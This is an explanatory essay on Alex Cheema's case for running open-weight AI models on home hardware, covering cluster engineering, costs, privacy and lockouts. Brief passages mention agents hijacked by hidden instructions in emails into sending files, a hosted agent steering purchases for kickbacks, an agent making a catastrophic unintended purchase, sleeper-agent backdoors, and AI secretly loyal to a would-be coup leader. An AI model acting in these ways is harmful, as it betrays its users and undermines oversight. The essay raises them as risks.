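# Alex Cheema's argument against control of AI by a few companies

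## Who is Alex Cheema, and what is he arguing?

Alex Cheema is co-founder and chief executive of EXO Labs, a London company that makes free software for running large AI models on computers people own. Since 2024 he has argued that a few companies should not control AI. He says people are coming to depend on AI, and most of it runs in data centers that belong to a handful of firms. Those firms handle their customers' data, can cut customers off, and can raise prices once customers have nowhere else to go. Cheema wants capable models that anyone can download, and hardware and software cheap enough that people can run them without a data center. In *Frontier AI at Home (literally)*, a workshop for software engineers, Cheema (2026) called this a "competing force" to the closed companies.

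### The basics, with one question

When someone types "Why is the sky blue?" into a chatbot, software first splits the sentence into tokens, the units of text that a language model takes in and puts out. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word answer is about 400 tokens. Companies that offer models over the internet usually charge by the token.

The tokens go into a model, which consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers used to predict the next token from the text so far. The developer finds those numbers by training, which means running the model over a vast amount of text and adjusting the weights whenever a prediction is off. Training takes months and a great many processors. Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer first processes the whole question about the sky at once, a stage engineers call prefill. Then it produces the answer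 one token at a time, a stage called decode, and for each new token it has to read weights from memory again. So a machine used for inference needs enough memory to hold the weights, and the memory must be fast enough to keep reading them, but the machine doesn't need to have been involved in training.

An ordinary chatbot sends the user's question to a data center, and the company that runs the service decides who may use it, what the model will refuse and how much to charge. Local AI runs the model on hardware the user controls, such as a laptop or a few linked desktop computers. According to EXO Labs, a user who has downloaded a model and the software can work without an internet connection, though tools that rely on a cloud service will still need one.

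This works only if the user can get the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, so people can use these closed models only through a service. DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the weights and run it. A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that outsiders can see how it was made or try to rebuild it. Companies often blur the difference. Baioumy and Cheema (2024), in *AI x Crypto Primer*, complained that Meta used the word "open" while keeping its training data private. Khalil, Cheema and colleagues (2026), in *State of the Union*, a conference panel on local AI, pointed to NVIDIA's Nemotron as a model that comes with data, weights and training recipes. Cheema's argument requires only the weights. At the workshop he noted that open-source efforts had largely gone into making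 training transparent, and said his subject was how to run a model one already has.

### From decentralized finance to EXO Labs

Cheema studied physics at the University of Oxford and later worked in decentralized finance, financial services that run on blockchains without a bank in the middle. *Alex Cheema*, a profile by AI Engineer, the conference series that hosted both the workshop and the panel, mentions infrastructure work at a firm called Portofino and a tool for constructing short proofs about graphs. In February 2024, he and Mohamed Baioumy, who has an Oxford doctorate in AI and robotics, published their 131-page primer on AI and cryptography. The two founded EXO Labs later that year.

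The company's main product is exo, an app that people install on each of their computers. The app finds the other machines, works out how they connect and how much memory each has, and splits a model among them. The main reason to split a model is that a strong open-weight one may be too big for any single machine's memory but fit across several. At the workshop, Cheema used exo to run a compressed version of GLM 5.1, an open-weight model released the day before, across four Mac Studios. Even compressed, the model took up almost 400 gigabytes.

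Machines that split a model between them have to keep exchanging partial results, which takes time. In the arrangement Cheema showed, every machine computes a share of every layer (one step in the model's chain of calculations), and the machines synchronize twice per layer. A model with 60 layers therefore needs 120 exchanges per token. Each exchange between linked Macs used to take 0.3 milliseconds, so the machines spent about 36 milliseconds per token communicating, and adding Macs made room for a bigger model without making it faster. EXO Labs then added remote direct memory access, which lets one Mac reach another's memory over a Thunderbolt cable with very little delay. Cheema says this cut each exchange to a few microseconds and the total per token to under a millisecond.

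Once the cluster is running, people can connect the chat or coding programs they already use, because exo accepts requests in the same formats as OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. EXO Labs also runs local.ai, a website where people can look up which models their hardware will run and how well. According to AI Engineer, the site compares combinations of hardware, model and settings by the quality of the work, the time it takes and the cost.

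Cheema has a commercial interest in the argument. EXO Labs gives its software away but seeks business from organizations that want help deploying it, and it stands to gain as more people run AI on their own machines. Companies that make those machines have also helped him. Gruber (2025) reported that Apple provided him with two Mac Studios with the maximum memory in 2025. NVIDIA gave his team a conference room at its headquarters and about three weeks of access to its engineers.

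### What he has said since 2024

Cheema was worried about a few companies controlling AI before EXO Labs existed. In a draft chapter of the primer, he and Baioumy wrote that the world was heading for a state where "a few big companies control the most powerful tool mankind has ever created". Elsewhere in the primer, they discussed agents, which are models that use tools and data to carry out tasks. They argued that if closed agents came to handle people's shopping, travel and money, the agents would be "virtual gatekeepers" to services and information, and their owners could change the agents' behavior with little accountability.

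In the primer, the two proposed crypto as the remedy. Open-source AI lacked talent, computing power and data, and tokens (digital coins) were meant to provide them by paying developers for contributions, opening up networks of processors that anyone could use without a cloud company's permission, and rewarding people who supply data through a browser extension. The two also saw it as an advantage that governments would find open-source AI hard to regulate, though many people who worry about AI would consider that a drawback.

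By November 2024, Cheema was proposing hardware as the remedy for control of AI by a few companies. In an interview for VentureBeat's *You can now run the most powerful open source AI models locally*, he described the training of large models as "highly centralized, limited to a few companies", and said he expected local clusters to spread from individuals to businesses. According to OODA Loop's brief of the same title, EXO Labs was founded in March 2024 to "democratize access to AI", in Cheema's words.

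The next month EXO Labs got a small language model running on a Windows 98 PC it had bought on eBay for £118.88. Press reports read this as a statement about corporate power. Summarizing the company's outlook, Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II* says EXO regards control of AI by "a handful of megacorps" as very bad for culture and truth, and TechSpot's *Llama language model tamed ancient Windows 98 computer* mentions stopping a few tech giants from monopolizing the technology. EXO Labs' own account, *Running Llama on Windows 98*, has no such warning. It is mostly about keyboards, file transfer and a 26-year-old compiler. Its larger claim, that the need to run frontier AI in data centers is "a transient state", is not about who owns them. In his post on X that day, Cheema celebrated the speed. He posted under the name "Alex Cheema - e/acc", the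 tag of effective accelerationism, a loose online movement in favor of building technology as fast as possible.

The demonstration is weak evidence. EXO Labs wrote, "If it runs on 25-year-old hardware, then it runs anywhere," but the model that ran well had 260,000 weights, which is tiny. The company estimated that a model with a billion weights, which is still small, would produce 0.0093 tokens per second, or nearly two minutes per token.

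In another post in the same holiday series, *Texting Your AI Assistant*, EXO Labs introduced the assistant as an "exocortex", an outer layer of one's own mind, "owned by you". In a later installment, EXO Labs argued that a local model only needs to come close to the best closed models, because a model with access to everything on a person's phone would serve that person better than a stronger one that knows little about them. *2024 Wrapped*, also in the series, said that "everyone should be able to run and control their own AI models". It also promised a more open license for the company's code, which EXO Labs now publishes under Apache 2.0, a license that lets anyone use, change and resell it.

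In 2025 the public case was mostly technical. Gruber quoted the company's slogan at the time, "AI you can trust with your data", which is about privacy. In his talk that year, *Large Scale AI on Apple Silicon*, Cheema discussed scientific inertia and did not mention corporate control. After Robert Millikan published a slightly wrong value for the electron's charge, later physicists adjusted their own results toward his for years. Cheema thinks something similar has happened with AI hardware, and he borrowed the researcher Sara Hooker's term "hardware lottery" for the way good ideas lose out when they don't suit the machines of the day. This matters to the larger argument because, if AI runs in data centers partly out of habit, engineers can work on a different arrangement.

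Cheema opened the spring 2026 workshop with the political argument that people now need AI to compete in almost any field, that a provider can lock them out, and that a closed market would let a few companies collect rent. He then spent most of the session on the engineering, covering memory, energy and software, and described his company's mission as bringing down the cost of running frontier AI (the most capable models of the moment) on local hardware. When someone in the audience asked how much he used his own cluster, he said utilization was "pretty low" and that he still used "a lot of" Opus, a closed model from Anthropic. His answer counts against reading his argument as a claim that local AI could already replace the cloud.

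That summer, on the panel, he spoke about businesses more than individuals. "They want control, they want sovereignty," he said of companies that buy AI. By sovereignty he meant being able to switch models if a provider withdraws access or changes its terms. He said these companies do not want Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, telling them what they can do. He recommended using closed models to build cheaper systems that run on open ones, and moving to those systems over time. The panelists did not all mean the same thing by "local". Ahmad Osman, who runs a company that packages open-source AI tools, counted rented clusters as local so long as the user controls the software and the weights, while EXO Labs uses the word only for models on one's own hardware. The session ended with a plug for Right to Intelligence, a campaign for open models.

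EXO Labs now says it is building "democratized, sovereign machine intelligence". The word "democratize" and Cheema's fear of control by a few companies both date back to 2024. "Sovereign" reflects concerns he has added since, about being cut off and about keeping a business running when a provider changes its mind.

By the 2026 workshop, Cheema had also dropped training from his argument and was discussing only inference. The 2024 mission, as Tom's Hardware quoted it, was to build open infrastructure for training frontier models as well as to "enable any human to run them anywhere", and in the 2025 talk he was still previewing research on cheaper training. The narrower goal is far more reachable, since a few desktop machines can run a model they could never have trained. But it leaves his users dependent on whoever does the training. Nobody can take back the weights already on their disks,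 but they will get the next, better model only if its developer decides to publish it.

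## Why does he say people should own the AI they depend on?

Cheema's opening remarks at the spring 2026 workshop were off the cuff, and he didn't set them out in steps, but they come to four claims:

1. AI is becoming an extension of a person's mind, and nobody should have to rent their mind.
2. An agent that is any use holds a great deal of personal data, so it matters whose computer it runs on.
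3. People now need AI to compete in their work, and a provider can lock them out.
4. If the best models stay closed, a few companies will have them and will charge whatever people's dependence lets them charge.

The claims don't depend on one another. Someone who rejects the idea of an extended mind can still worry about having their account closed. The claims also don't all require the same remedy, and some people with these worries could accept much less than owning a stack of Mac Studios.

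### AI as part of one's mind

The name EXO comes from "exocortex". Cheema told the workshop that AI was turning from a chat window into an "extension of yourself", and asked, "do I actually want to rent my brain?" He then quoted the line "Not your weights, not your brain", which he credited to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI.

The line adapts a cryptocurrency slogan, "Not your keys, not your coins." To spend a coin, a person needs a secret number called a private key. People who leave their coins with an exchange usually let the exchange hold the keys, so they have only a company's promise to pay. When the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its customers could not withdraw their coins. Cheema came to AI from decentralized finance, where people often repeat the slogan.

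The comparison holds in that a subscriber to a closed model, like an FTX customer, has only a company's promise. But a person who loses one chatbot can sign up for another the same afternoon, while FTX's customers couldn't replace their money so easily. Weights also aren't personal in the way a key is, since everyone who downloads GLM 5.1 gets the same file. If an AI system is part of a person's mind, that is because it has that person's notes, messages, old conversations and standing instructions. The person could keep all of this in ordinary files at home and rent whichever model reads them best. Taken literally, then, the exocortex argument supports owning this stored memory more than owning the weights.

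Cheema expects that to change. He described continual learning, in which a model keeps training while someone uses it, so each person ends up with "their own version of their model weights". Those weights would hold things that exist nowhere else, so losing them would be much more like losing part of a mind. He thought the technique might take off in 2026. The slogan fits these predicted models better than the ones he was running that day.

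Karpathy has since joined Anthropic, which keeps its weights private. The blogger Andy congratulated him on the move in *Dear Andrej Karpathy* in May 2026. Karpathy's choice of employer doesn't affect whether the line is true, but it is relevant to anyone who quotes the line as his verdict on closed models.

A simpler reason to want control doesn't depend on a theory of the mind. Soumith Chintala, who co-founded PyTorch, the software behind a large share of AI models, worked at Meta when he gave the talk *What does it take to build a personal, local, private AI Agent* (Chintala, 2025). In it, he asked why people trust a free email service with their tax papers. He answered that they know what email will do: "Email in, reply out." If the service started answering some messages by itself, he said, they would start thinking about the worst thing it could write to their boss. An agent acts by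 itself all the time. Its provider also has to make money, and Chintala imagined a hosted shopping agent that starts buying only from sellers who pay the provider a kickback.

That is an ordinary conflict of interest, and running the agent at home removes the provider's side of it but doesn't make the agent more careful. Chintala gave the example of an agent that tries to reorder laundry detergent and buys a Tesla. He wanted better software for spotting such "catastrophic actions" before an agent takes them, whether the agent runs locally or in the cloud.

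### What stays private

Cheema imagines a box at home with access to all its owner's data. It would run an agent such as OpenClaw, and the owner could send it instructions by phone from anywhere. His team already reaches its own cluster this way through Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into a private network.

With this arrangement, the prompts and documents never reach an AI company, so the company can't keep them, train on them, lose them in a breach or hand them to a court. Chintala thinks this matters most for things people would never say out loud. He said the law requires providers to do some logging and safety checking even under strict business contracts, and he didn't want to risk being prosecuted for "thought crimes".

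But most of the data is already stored elsewhere. Chintala described an agent with access to his Gmail, WhatsApp and calendar that wrongly tells him his prescription hasn't come through, because the pharmacy's text went to iMessage. To be useful, an agent has to see all of these, and Google still has the mail even when the model runs at home. Running it there prevents one more company from combining the owner's mail, messages and bank account data, which is worth having but doesn't make the data fully private. The agent also sends out information as it works, since even a web search reveals something about the task to the search company.

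Keeping everything on one machine is also a security risk. The machine can be controlled from a phone on the other side of the world, and it runs software that acts without asking. An intruder who gets in has access to everything, and households don't employ security staff. An attacker may not even need to break in, because agents read emails and web pages, and instructions hidden in them can trick a model, including a local one, into sending files to a stranger.

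Confidential computing offers privacy without requiring users to own the hardware. The provider runs the model inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a signed report from the chip showing which software it has loaded. TWIML AI's *The Decentralized Future of Private AI with Illia Polosukhin* describes a cloud that Near AI built on this idea. Polosukhin, Near AI's co-founder, was an author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. His system is meant to protect the developer's weights as well as the user's data. That could let people use a closed model privately, which they can't do with local AI unless the developer hands over the weights. But they have to trust the chip's maker, and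 researchers have broken into enclaves before.

Cheema has known about such methods since at least 2024, when he and Baioumy wrote a primer that used the company Privasea as its first example. Privasea works with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, so a provider can run the model without seeing the prompt. If such methods become efficient enough, privacy will no longer be much of a reason to own the hardware, though a provider could still close a user's account, even with a perfect enclave.

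### Being cut off

A friend of Cheema's who works in cybersecurity was doing penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak spots. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all locked him out. Cheema called the work "pretty innocent", but a provider can't always tell a hired tester from a criminal. He didn't say what the friend had typed, how long the lockouts lasted or whether anyone reviewed them, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the story.

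The friend lost access to all three competing companies. Dissatisfied customers are usually told to go elsewhere, but that doesn't work when every seller has much the same rule.

On the summer panel with Khalil and colleagues, Cheema applied the point to businesses, which he said don't want to get "rug pulled" from one day to the next "because of some safety risk or whatever". The term, also crypto slang, refers to the people behind a coin vanishing with the investors' money.

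Anthropic's customers had just lost access to its two most advanced models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw them, and they came back on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) discusses this alongside OpenAI's decision to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and calls the result a licensing system in practice. Another speaker on Cheema's panel welcomed the return of Fable, one of Anthropic's models, as a "good reminder" of why people who build things need access to frontier intelligence.

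The episode supports Cheema's worry, but the order came from a source he hadn't described. He had talked about companies not wanting Dario Amodei to tell them what to do, and in this case the government told Amodei's company what to do. A customer with accounts at several labs could have switched for those nineteen days, but a government that can give this order to one American lab can give it to the others. A customer with model weights on their own disk could have kept using the model.

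Owning the weights wouldn't have put the customer beyond the state's reach. A government can stop the next release, tell websites to take the files down, or forbid businesses to use a given model, and a bank will obey whether or not it has a copy. Owning the weights does protect a customer from having the model suddenly switched off. A business that wants only that protection can keep an open-weight model as a spare and go on using the closed one. The investment firm Sequoia Capital gives start-ups similar advice in *Own Your Intelligence*. It encourages them to own some of their AI "down to the weights" and says it is "definitely not" telling them to drop Opus or GPT.

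The spare doesn't have to be in the office either. In *How small can we go?*, Eugene Cheah, whose company hosts open models, told Stan that it would run GLM 5.2 on a machine reserved for one customer from about $7,500 a month. Cheah had a commercial interest in the arrangement, but it is a real middle course. The customer depends on a hosting company instead of the model's developer, and the host is easier to replace because the same weights will run on another company's machine.

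| Arrangement | Who could read the prompts | Who could cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, used as a service | The provider | The provider, or a government that orders it to |
| Closed model in a secure enclave | Nobody, if the chip's protection holds | The provider, or a government that orders it to |
| Open-weight model on a rented machine | The hosting company, in principle | The hosting company, though the customer can move |
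| Open-weight model on one's own machine | Anyone who breaks into it | Nobody at a distance |

Owning the weights also keeps the model, including its flaws, from changing overnight as a hosted model can. Khalil and colleagues pointed out that a business building on a model needs to know which version it is running and to decide for itself when to update.

### A few companies with the best models

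Near the end of his opening, Cheema described "two realities". In the closed one, there is a "massive power law", a very lopsided market in which a few companies have the most capable models. He says these companies will "rent-seek" because that makes them the most money. Economists use "rent" for what a firm earns by controlling something scarce, beyond what it needs to stay in business. Cheema means that the companies will take advantage of customers who can't leave. In the other reality, they face competition from open models that people can run without a data center.

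That is a claim about economic power, but he and Baioumy had earlier made a political one too. In the primer, they worried that OpenAI could become the next Amazon as well as the next Google if people let its agents do their shopping. They also saw the row over alleged bias in Google's Gemini in early 2024 as an early example of what happens when big companies control and gatekeep powerful AI. Falling prices would address the worry about rent but not the one about control, because a company can sell a model very cheaply and still decide what hundreds of millions of people will hear from it.

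The argument is weakest so far on prices, because the labs already compete. On the summer panel with Khalil and colleagues, the video maker Matthew Berman cited a post by Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Armstrong had written that his company's use of tokens was exploding while its costs stayed flat, because it mixed models instead of sending every job to the most expensive one. Customers who can mix models this way aren't captive. Cheema sounded more cheerful than he had in the spring. He said that a few years ago nobody knew whether everyone would end up using one big model, but "clearly that is not what people want."

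He could reply that open models are part of the competition. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from July 2026, argues that open weights create competition among clouds, chips and applications as well as among developers. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it profits when more people run models. The point is still reasonable, though we can't tell from Coinbase's flat bill how much of the saving came from open models and how much from closed labs undercutting one another.

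A harder problem for Cheema is that large technology companies make some of the open models he favors. The ones he praised or ran at the workshop included Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, and Google is one of the three companies that locked out his friend. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn in a law review article that technology giants can use openness to entrench their power. A company that gives a model away can draw developers to its tools, undercut a rival that makes its money by selling access, and stop publishing models when doing so is no longer profitable.

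Chintala is more hopeful about this. He said open models should improve faster for each dollar spent, because open developers build on one another's work while each closed lab improves only its own model. Cheema made a similar point on the panel, saying that developers in an open ecosystem can try several paths at once. Both may be right about the pace of improvement, but somebody still has to pay for the first training run.

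Training may get easier to share. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that cut the amount of data that processors must exchange during training by a factor of a thousand or more, so a developer no longer needs one enormous cluster. A group of universities or small companies might then train a model together. Cheema once hoped for something like this, but he had stopped arguing for it by 2026.

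Local AI still depends on suppliers. The four Mac Studios on stage had 512 gigabytes of memory each, and Cheema mentioned that Apple had recently stopped selling that version. Anyone copying his setup would be limited to 256 gigabytes per machine. His fast links between Macs also depend on Apple. When an audience member tried to add a laptop to the cluster, its owner first had to enable a feature in Apple's recovery mode. Chintala gave up on running an agent on his iPhone because of Apple's limits on background software, and recommended a Mac mini instead. NVIDIA is the main alternative to Apple, and *Sovereign AI*, a post on the blog of the open-source AI company Mozilla.ai, describes NVIDIA and the chip manufacturer TSMC as the foundation of the whole industry. By its account, most companies can hope to own only the software on top.

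Relying on Apple for hardware is a milder dependence than the one Cheema complains of. Apple can refuse to sell someone another machine, but it doesn't charge by the token for using one they already own or read their prompts. Cheema's answer is to mix brands. He told the workshop that the best value at the moment comes from "bits and pieces" of different hardware, and he was open to EXO Labs one day helping to build its own hardware.

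Cheema said less about how developers train the models. People who own the weights can adjust a model, but they had no say in what went into it and may not be able to find out. In CEOInterviews' *Andrej Karpathy on open source AI*, Karpathy compares releasing weights to releasing the finished binary of an operating system, which people can use without having what they would need to build it themselves. So "not your weights, not your brain" slightly overstates what owning the weights gives people. TWIML AI reports that Polosukhin wants training itself to be open, because a developer could otherwise plant hidden biases or a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until something triggers it. Even if a person owned such a model and ran it offline, the developer's training would still influence the advice it gave.

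### Others with the same worry

People who would address the concentration of AI differently also worry about hidden loyalties. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a head of state or the leader of an AI company could use AI to seize a country. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse, but machines could replace them. The three researchers fear AI systems that are loyal to one person, openly or secretly, and a leader with sole access to the most capable systems. They recommend rules on what AI may do for those in power, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the strongest systems for several independent bodies.

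Local AI would help a little against coups, because a would-be dictator couldn't turn off or listen in on models that run in millions of homes. But people can run only the models that developers release, and the danger in the Forethought report comes from those that developers keep to themselves. Cheema himself thinks people may eventually do 99 percent of things locally, while the hardest problems, such as curing diseases, will still take billions of dollars' worth of computing. If he is right, ordinary users will be independent and have less reason to worry about subscription prices. But the greatest capabilities will stay with whoever can afford the data centers, so local AI would do little to reduce the risk of a coup.

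Alex Chalmers of the Cosmos Institute, whom Belshaw quotes at length in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, is blunter about the limits of decentralization. He is arguing with groups such as the AI Now Institute, which he says want to move authority over AI from companies and regulators to the communities it affects. Some of his argument also applies to Cheema. Chalmers writes that a handful of labs control the most powerful models, and that no amount of "deployment-side checks and balances" can change that. He expects that community-run alternatives will never match the labs.

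Chalmers wants power to be "answerable to more than one authority at a time". Professional bodies, universities and open-source communities would each govern the use of AI in the fields they know, and the labs would have to satisfy all of them rather than win over a single regulator. That leaves room for people like Cheema, since a hospital or a law society can bargain harder with a lab if it has a decent open model to fall back on. The two differ on the role of the state. Chalmers would have governments coordinate on the security of frontier weights and on thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which means giving them some veto power. That veto would add another way for Cheema's customers to lose a model overnight.

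## Can people afford to run strong models on their own hardware?

Nobody else can switch off a model stored on a customer's own disk, but the customer still needs a machine that can run it. Cheema said at the workshop that having to buy a million dollars' worth of hardware would be a "massive barrier". In that case, free downloads would do little to reduce a few companies' control of AI. The hardware already costs far less than a million dollars, but renting has become cheap too.

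### What the machine has to do

The weights have to fit in memory, because a machine that keeps fetching them from disk is far too slow. Cheema loosely described GLM-5.1 as a trillion-parameter model (a parameter is a weight), but the write-up of his workshop gives the actual number as 754 billion. Each weight takes two bytes, so the full model needs about 1.5 terabytes. Three Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes each could hold it but would have almost no room left for the conversation, so in practice the model needs four. Rounding each weight to four bits, or half a byte, shrinks the model to about 377 gigabytes. Engineers call this rounding quantization, and Cheema used a four-bit copy in his demonstration.

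Once the model fits in memory, its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes the machine can read per second, because the machine reads weights again for every token it generates. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a "dense" model, meaning it uses all 405 billion weights for each token. Even at four bits per weight, that is about 200 gigabytes per token, and a MacBook that reads 546 gigabytes per second needs more than a third of a second to read them.

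Most large open models now use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5, the model before GLM-5.1, has 744 billion weights but uses only 40 billion per token. At two bytes each, those 40 billion weights take up 80 gigabytes, which the computer has to read for every token. A Mac Studio reads about 800 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most 10 tokens a second if it had room for the whole model. Four that shared the work perfectly could produce at most 40.

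The machines in a cluster can't split the work of running a model perfectly, because they have to keep synchronizing. A cluster that produces 20 tokens a second has 50 milliseconds for each token, and the 36 milliseconds of communication in Cheema's example would use most of that. Direct memory access leaves nearly all of the time for running the model.

In prefill, by contrast, the machine works on all the tokens in the prompt together, so the limit is how fast it can calculate, and Macs are weak at this. Cheema estimated that a Mac Studio has about a tenth of the computing power of an RTX 5090, an NVIDIA graphics card with only 32 gigabytes of memory. He thinks prefill matters less than people assume, since a well-designed agent keeps most of its prompt the same from one step to the next and can reuse earlier work. A long new document still has to go through prefill, so he paired a MacBook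 with a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop machine that cost about $4,000 in the spring. He used the Spark for prefill and the MacBook for decode. After several failed attempts, the two machines together processed a research paper in 4.8 seconds, compared with about seven for the MacBook alone.

### The speeds he reports

When Cheema first ran Llama 405B locally, he got two tokens a second, which he told the panel "wasn't useful". By spring 2026, he estimated that about $40,000 of Mac Studios would run the full GLM-5.1 at about 20 tokens a second. He thought cloud users were used to about 50.

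That summer, according to Khalil and colleagues, EXO Labs ran Nemotron 3 Ultra, an NVIDIA model with 550 billion weights, on four Sparks at 30 tokens a second. Four Sparks cost about $16,000 at the spring price, so this was a big improvement on the Macs. But Cheema didn't say how long the prompt was, how many requests the machines were handling or how heavily his team had compressed the model. They must have compressed it, since four Sparks have 512 gigabytes of memory in total and the full model needs 1.1 terabytes.

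He also reported making the Spark ten times faster in about three weeks than it was in a setup NVIDIA had published, but he didn't say on what task. He said the work involved no new inventions and was mostly changing settings meant for data centers. At the workshop he said his team had also made Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 run 30 percent faster on Macs by merging steps that the software had been launching separately. If more gains like these remain, local AI should get cheaper even on the machines people already have.

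Cheema himself warned the workshop about some claims that huge models can run on small machines. Some people compress a large model to one bit per weight, which may make it worse than a smaller uncompressed model. Others run Kimi, a very large Chinese open model, on a MacBook by using two experts per token instead of the eight its developer intended.

Cheema forecast that within 18 months $5,000 would buy "close to frontier level performance running quite fast". He said GLM 5.1 had come out the day before he spoke, and OpenRouter's *GLM 5.1* dates its release to April 7, 2026, so the 18 months end around October 2027. Going from $40,000 and 20 tokens a second to $5,000 and 50 would be a twentyfold improvement in speed per dollar. Cheema believes better models, software and hardware together could bring a hundredfold improvement. In the meantime, he wouldn't tell friends to spend $5,000 unless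 they wanted to experiment.

Eight months later, smaller models have made part of the forecast look plausible. Doubleword, a company that hosts open models, offers GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion weights and uses 18 billion per token. Doubleword says it is better at coding, tool use and general tasks than GLM-5.2, which Cheema called "Opus level" in the summer. At four bits per weight, Flash takes about 160 gigabytes. Two Sparks, which would cost about $8,000 at the spring price, could hold it, and their bandwidth would allow at most 60 tokens a second.

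The strongest open models have become harder to run at home. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and needs 550 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per weight. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and needs 1.4 terabytes. So by October 2027, $5,000 may well buy hardware that can run a model as good as the frontier models of spring 2026, but it is much less likely to buy hardware that can run one as good as the frontier models at that time.

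### Buying the machine or renting the model

Cheema told the workshop that people who buy such a box will "never have to pay for a token again", only for electricity. A cluster running nonstop at 20 tokens a second produces about 631 million tokens a year. On the panel, he mentioned giant models that cost $50 per million tokens. At that price, a year's output would be worth about $31,500, so $40,000 of Macs would pay for themselves in about 15 months.

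But the Macs run GLM-5.1, not a $50 model, and their owner could rent GLM-5.1 instead. Z.ai's *Pricing* page lists it at $4.40 per million tokens of output. In August, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, offered it for about $3.04. One host, Doubleword, retired the model on October 30, according to its *GLM-5.1* page, which recommends GLM 5.3. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* page lists that model at $4.40, or $2.20 for customers who can wait up to 24 hours.

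| What the customer rents | Price per million output tokens | Price of 631 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cheema's example of a giant model | $50.00 | $31,500 |
| GLM-5.1 from Z.ai, its developer | $4.40 | $2,780 |
| GLM-5.1 through OpenRouter, August 2026 | $3.04 | $1,910 |
| GLM 5.3 from Doubleword, at once | $4.40 | $2,780 |
| GLM 5.3 from Doubleword, within 24 hours | $2.20 | $1,390 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash from Doubleword, at once | $0.50 | $315 |

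At $4.40, the Macs would take more than 14 years to pay for themselves, not counting electricity. If the four Macs drew 800 watts in total, a year's power would cost about $1,050 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, over a third of the cost of renting.

The table leaves out input, which hosts also charge for. An agent may read far more than it writes, but much of that is text the host has already processed, which Z.ai bills at only $0.26 per million tokens. With ten such tokens for each one written, the yearly bill would be about $4,400, and the Macs would take about nine years to pay for themselves if they ran constantly.

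The comparison doesn't favor Cheema's Macs for heavy users either. Cheema said he knew people who spent $1,000 a day on tokens. If they spent it all on output at $50 per million, they were getting 20 million tokens a day, while his Macs would produce 1.7 million.

A household could try to sell its spare capacity. Someone at the workshop compared this to cryptocurrency mining, which people did at home until large operations made it unprofitable. Cheema agreed that merely renting out hardware wouldn't work. He imagined a very cheap service that would use idle machines to finish jobs within 24 hours, but thought it would make sense only with an enormous number of machines. Doubleword already sells that kind of service. At its price, the $40,000 cluster would bring in less than $1,400 a year, most of which would go on electricity.

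Buying the machine can still make sense for someone who needs privacy or protection from being cut off, but they are paying for those things. For most people, it won't save money.

### Why the cloud is cheaper

When a machine generates text for one person, its processor spends most of its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. A cloud provider can read a set of weights once and use it for many customers' requests, which is called batching. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford and the cloud company Together AI, found that data-center processors got 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy when handling 64 requests together as when handling one at a time.

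Cheema himself said that local AI would always look expensive if the cloud were a hundred times cheaper per token. He gave three answers to this problem.

Cheema argued that a single user will soon have many requests running together. He pointed to Grok 4.20, which puts several agents to work on one question, and suggested that a home machine might run eight requests at once. He also pointed to search, where a model writes, say, ten answers and a second model picks the best. He cited work by the AI company Hugging Face in which a model with about a billion weights matched a bigger one this way.

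Both would help. In the best case, the four Macs would run eight requests at full speed, a year's output would be worth about $22,000 at $4.40 per million tokens, and the Macs would pay for themselves in under two years. But in a mixture-of-experts model, eight requests will mostly need different experts, so the machine has to read many more weights and gains less from batching than it would with a dense model. More work per user means home machines waste less, but the cloud keeps an advantage because it can batch the same eight requests with everyone else's.

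His third reply, continual learning, is stronger. If a model keeps training on each person's data until everyone has different weights, a provider can't use one set of weights to serve all its customers. Cheema said this would "completely break cloud unit economics" and make local AI about ten times better relative to the cloud. He acknowledged that the effect depends on how much of the model changes. If personal training alters only a small part, the provider can still run the shared part for many customers at once and add each customer's part separately. If it alters everything, every customer needs a private copy of the model, which is expensive to keep in a data center. But people at home would then have to do the training themselves, and Macs lack the computing power that training depends on.

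### How much intelligence do people need?

Cheema's case for local AI rests on cheaper hardware and on his view that most tasks reach a point where a smarter model adds little. He gave the example of dictation software, where nobody wants a model with ten trillion weights to think for several minutes once the transcript is accurate. He expects the same of summaries, to-do lists and email, which is why he says people may eventually do 99 percent of things locally.

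The Stanford study is the best test of that idea so far, and he cited it at the workshop. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion weights per token on about a million questions. Half were real prompts sent to ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems. In 2023 the best local model handled 23.2 percent of the questions. By 2025 OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which fits in the memory of a single Spark, handled 71.3 percent. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the same period, with better models contributing a factor of about 3.1 and better chips a factor of about 1.7.

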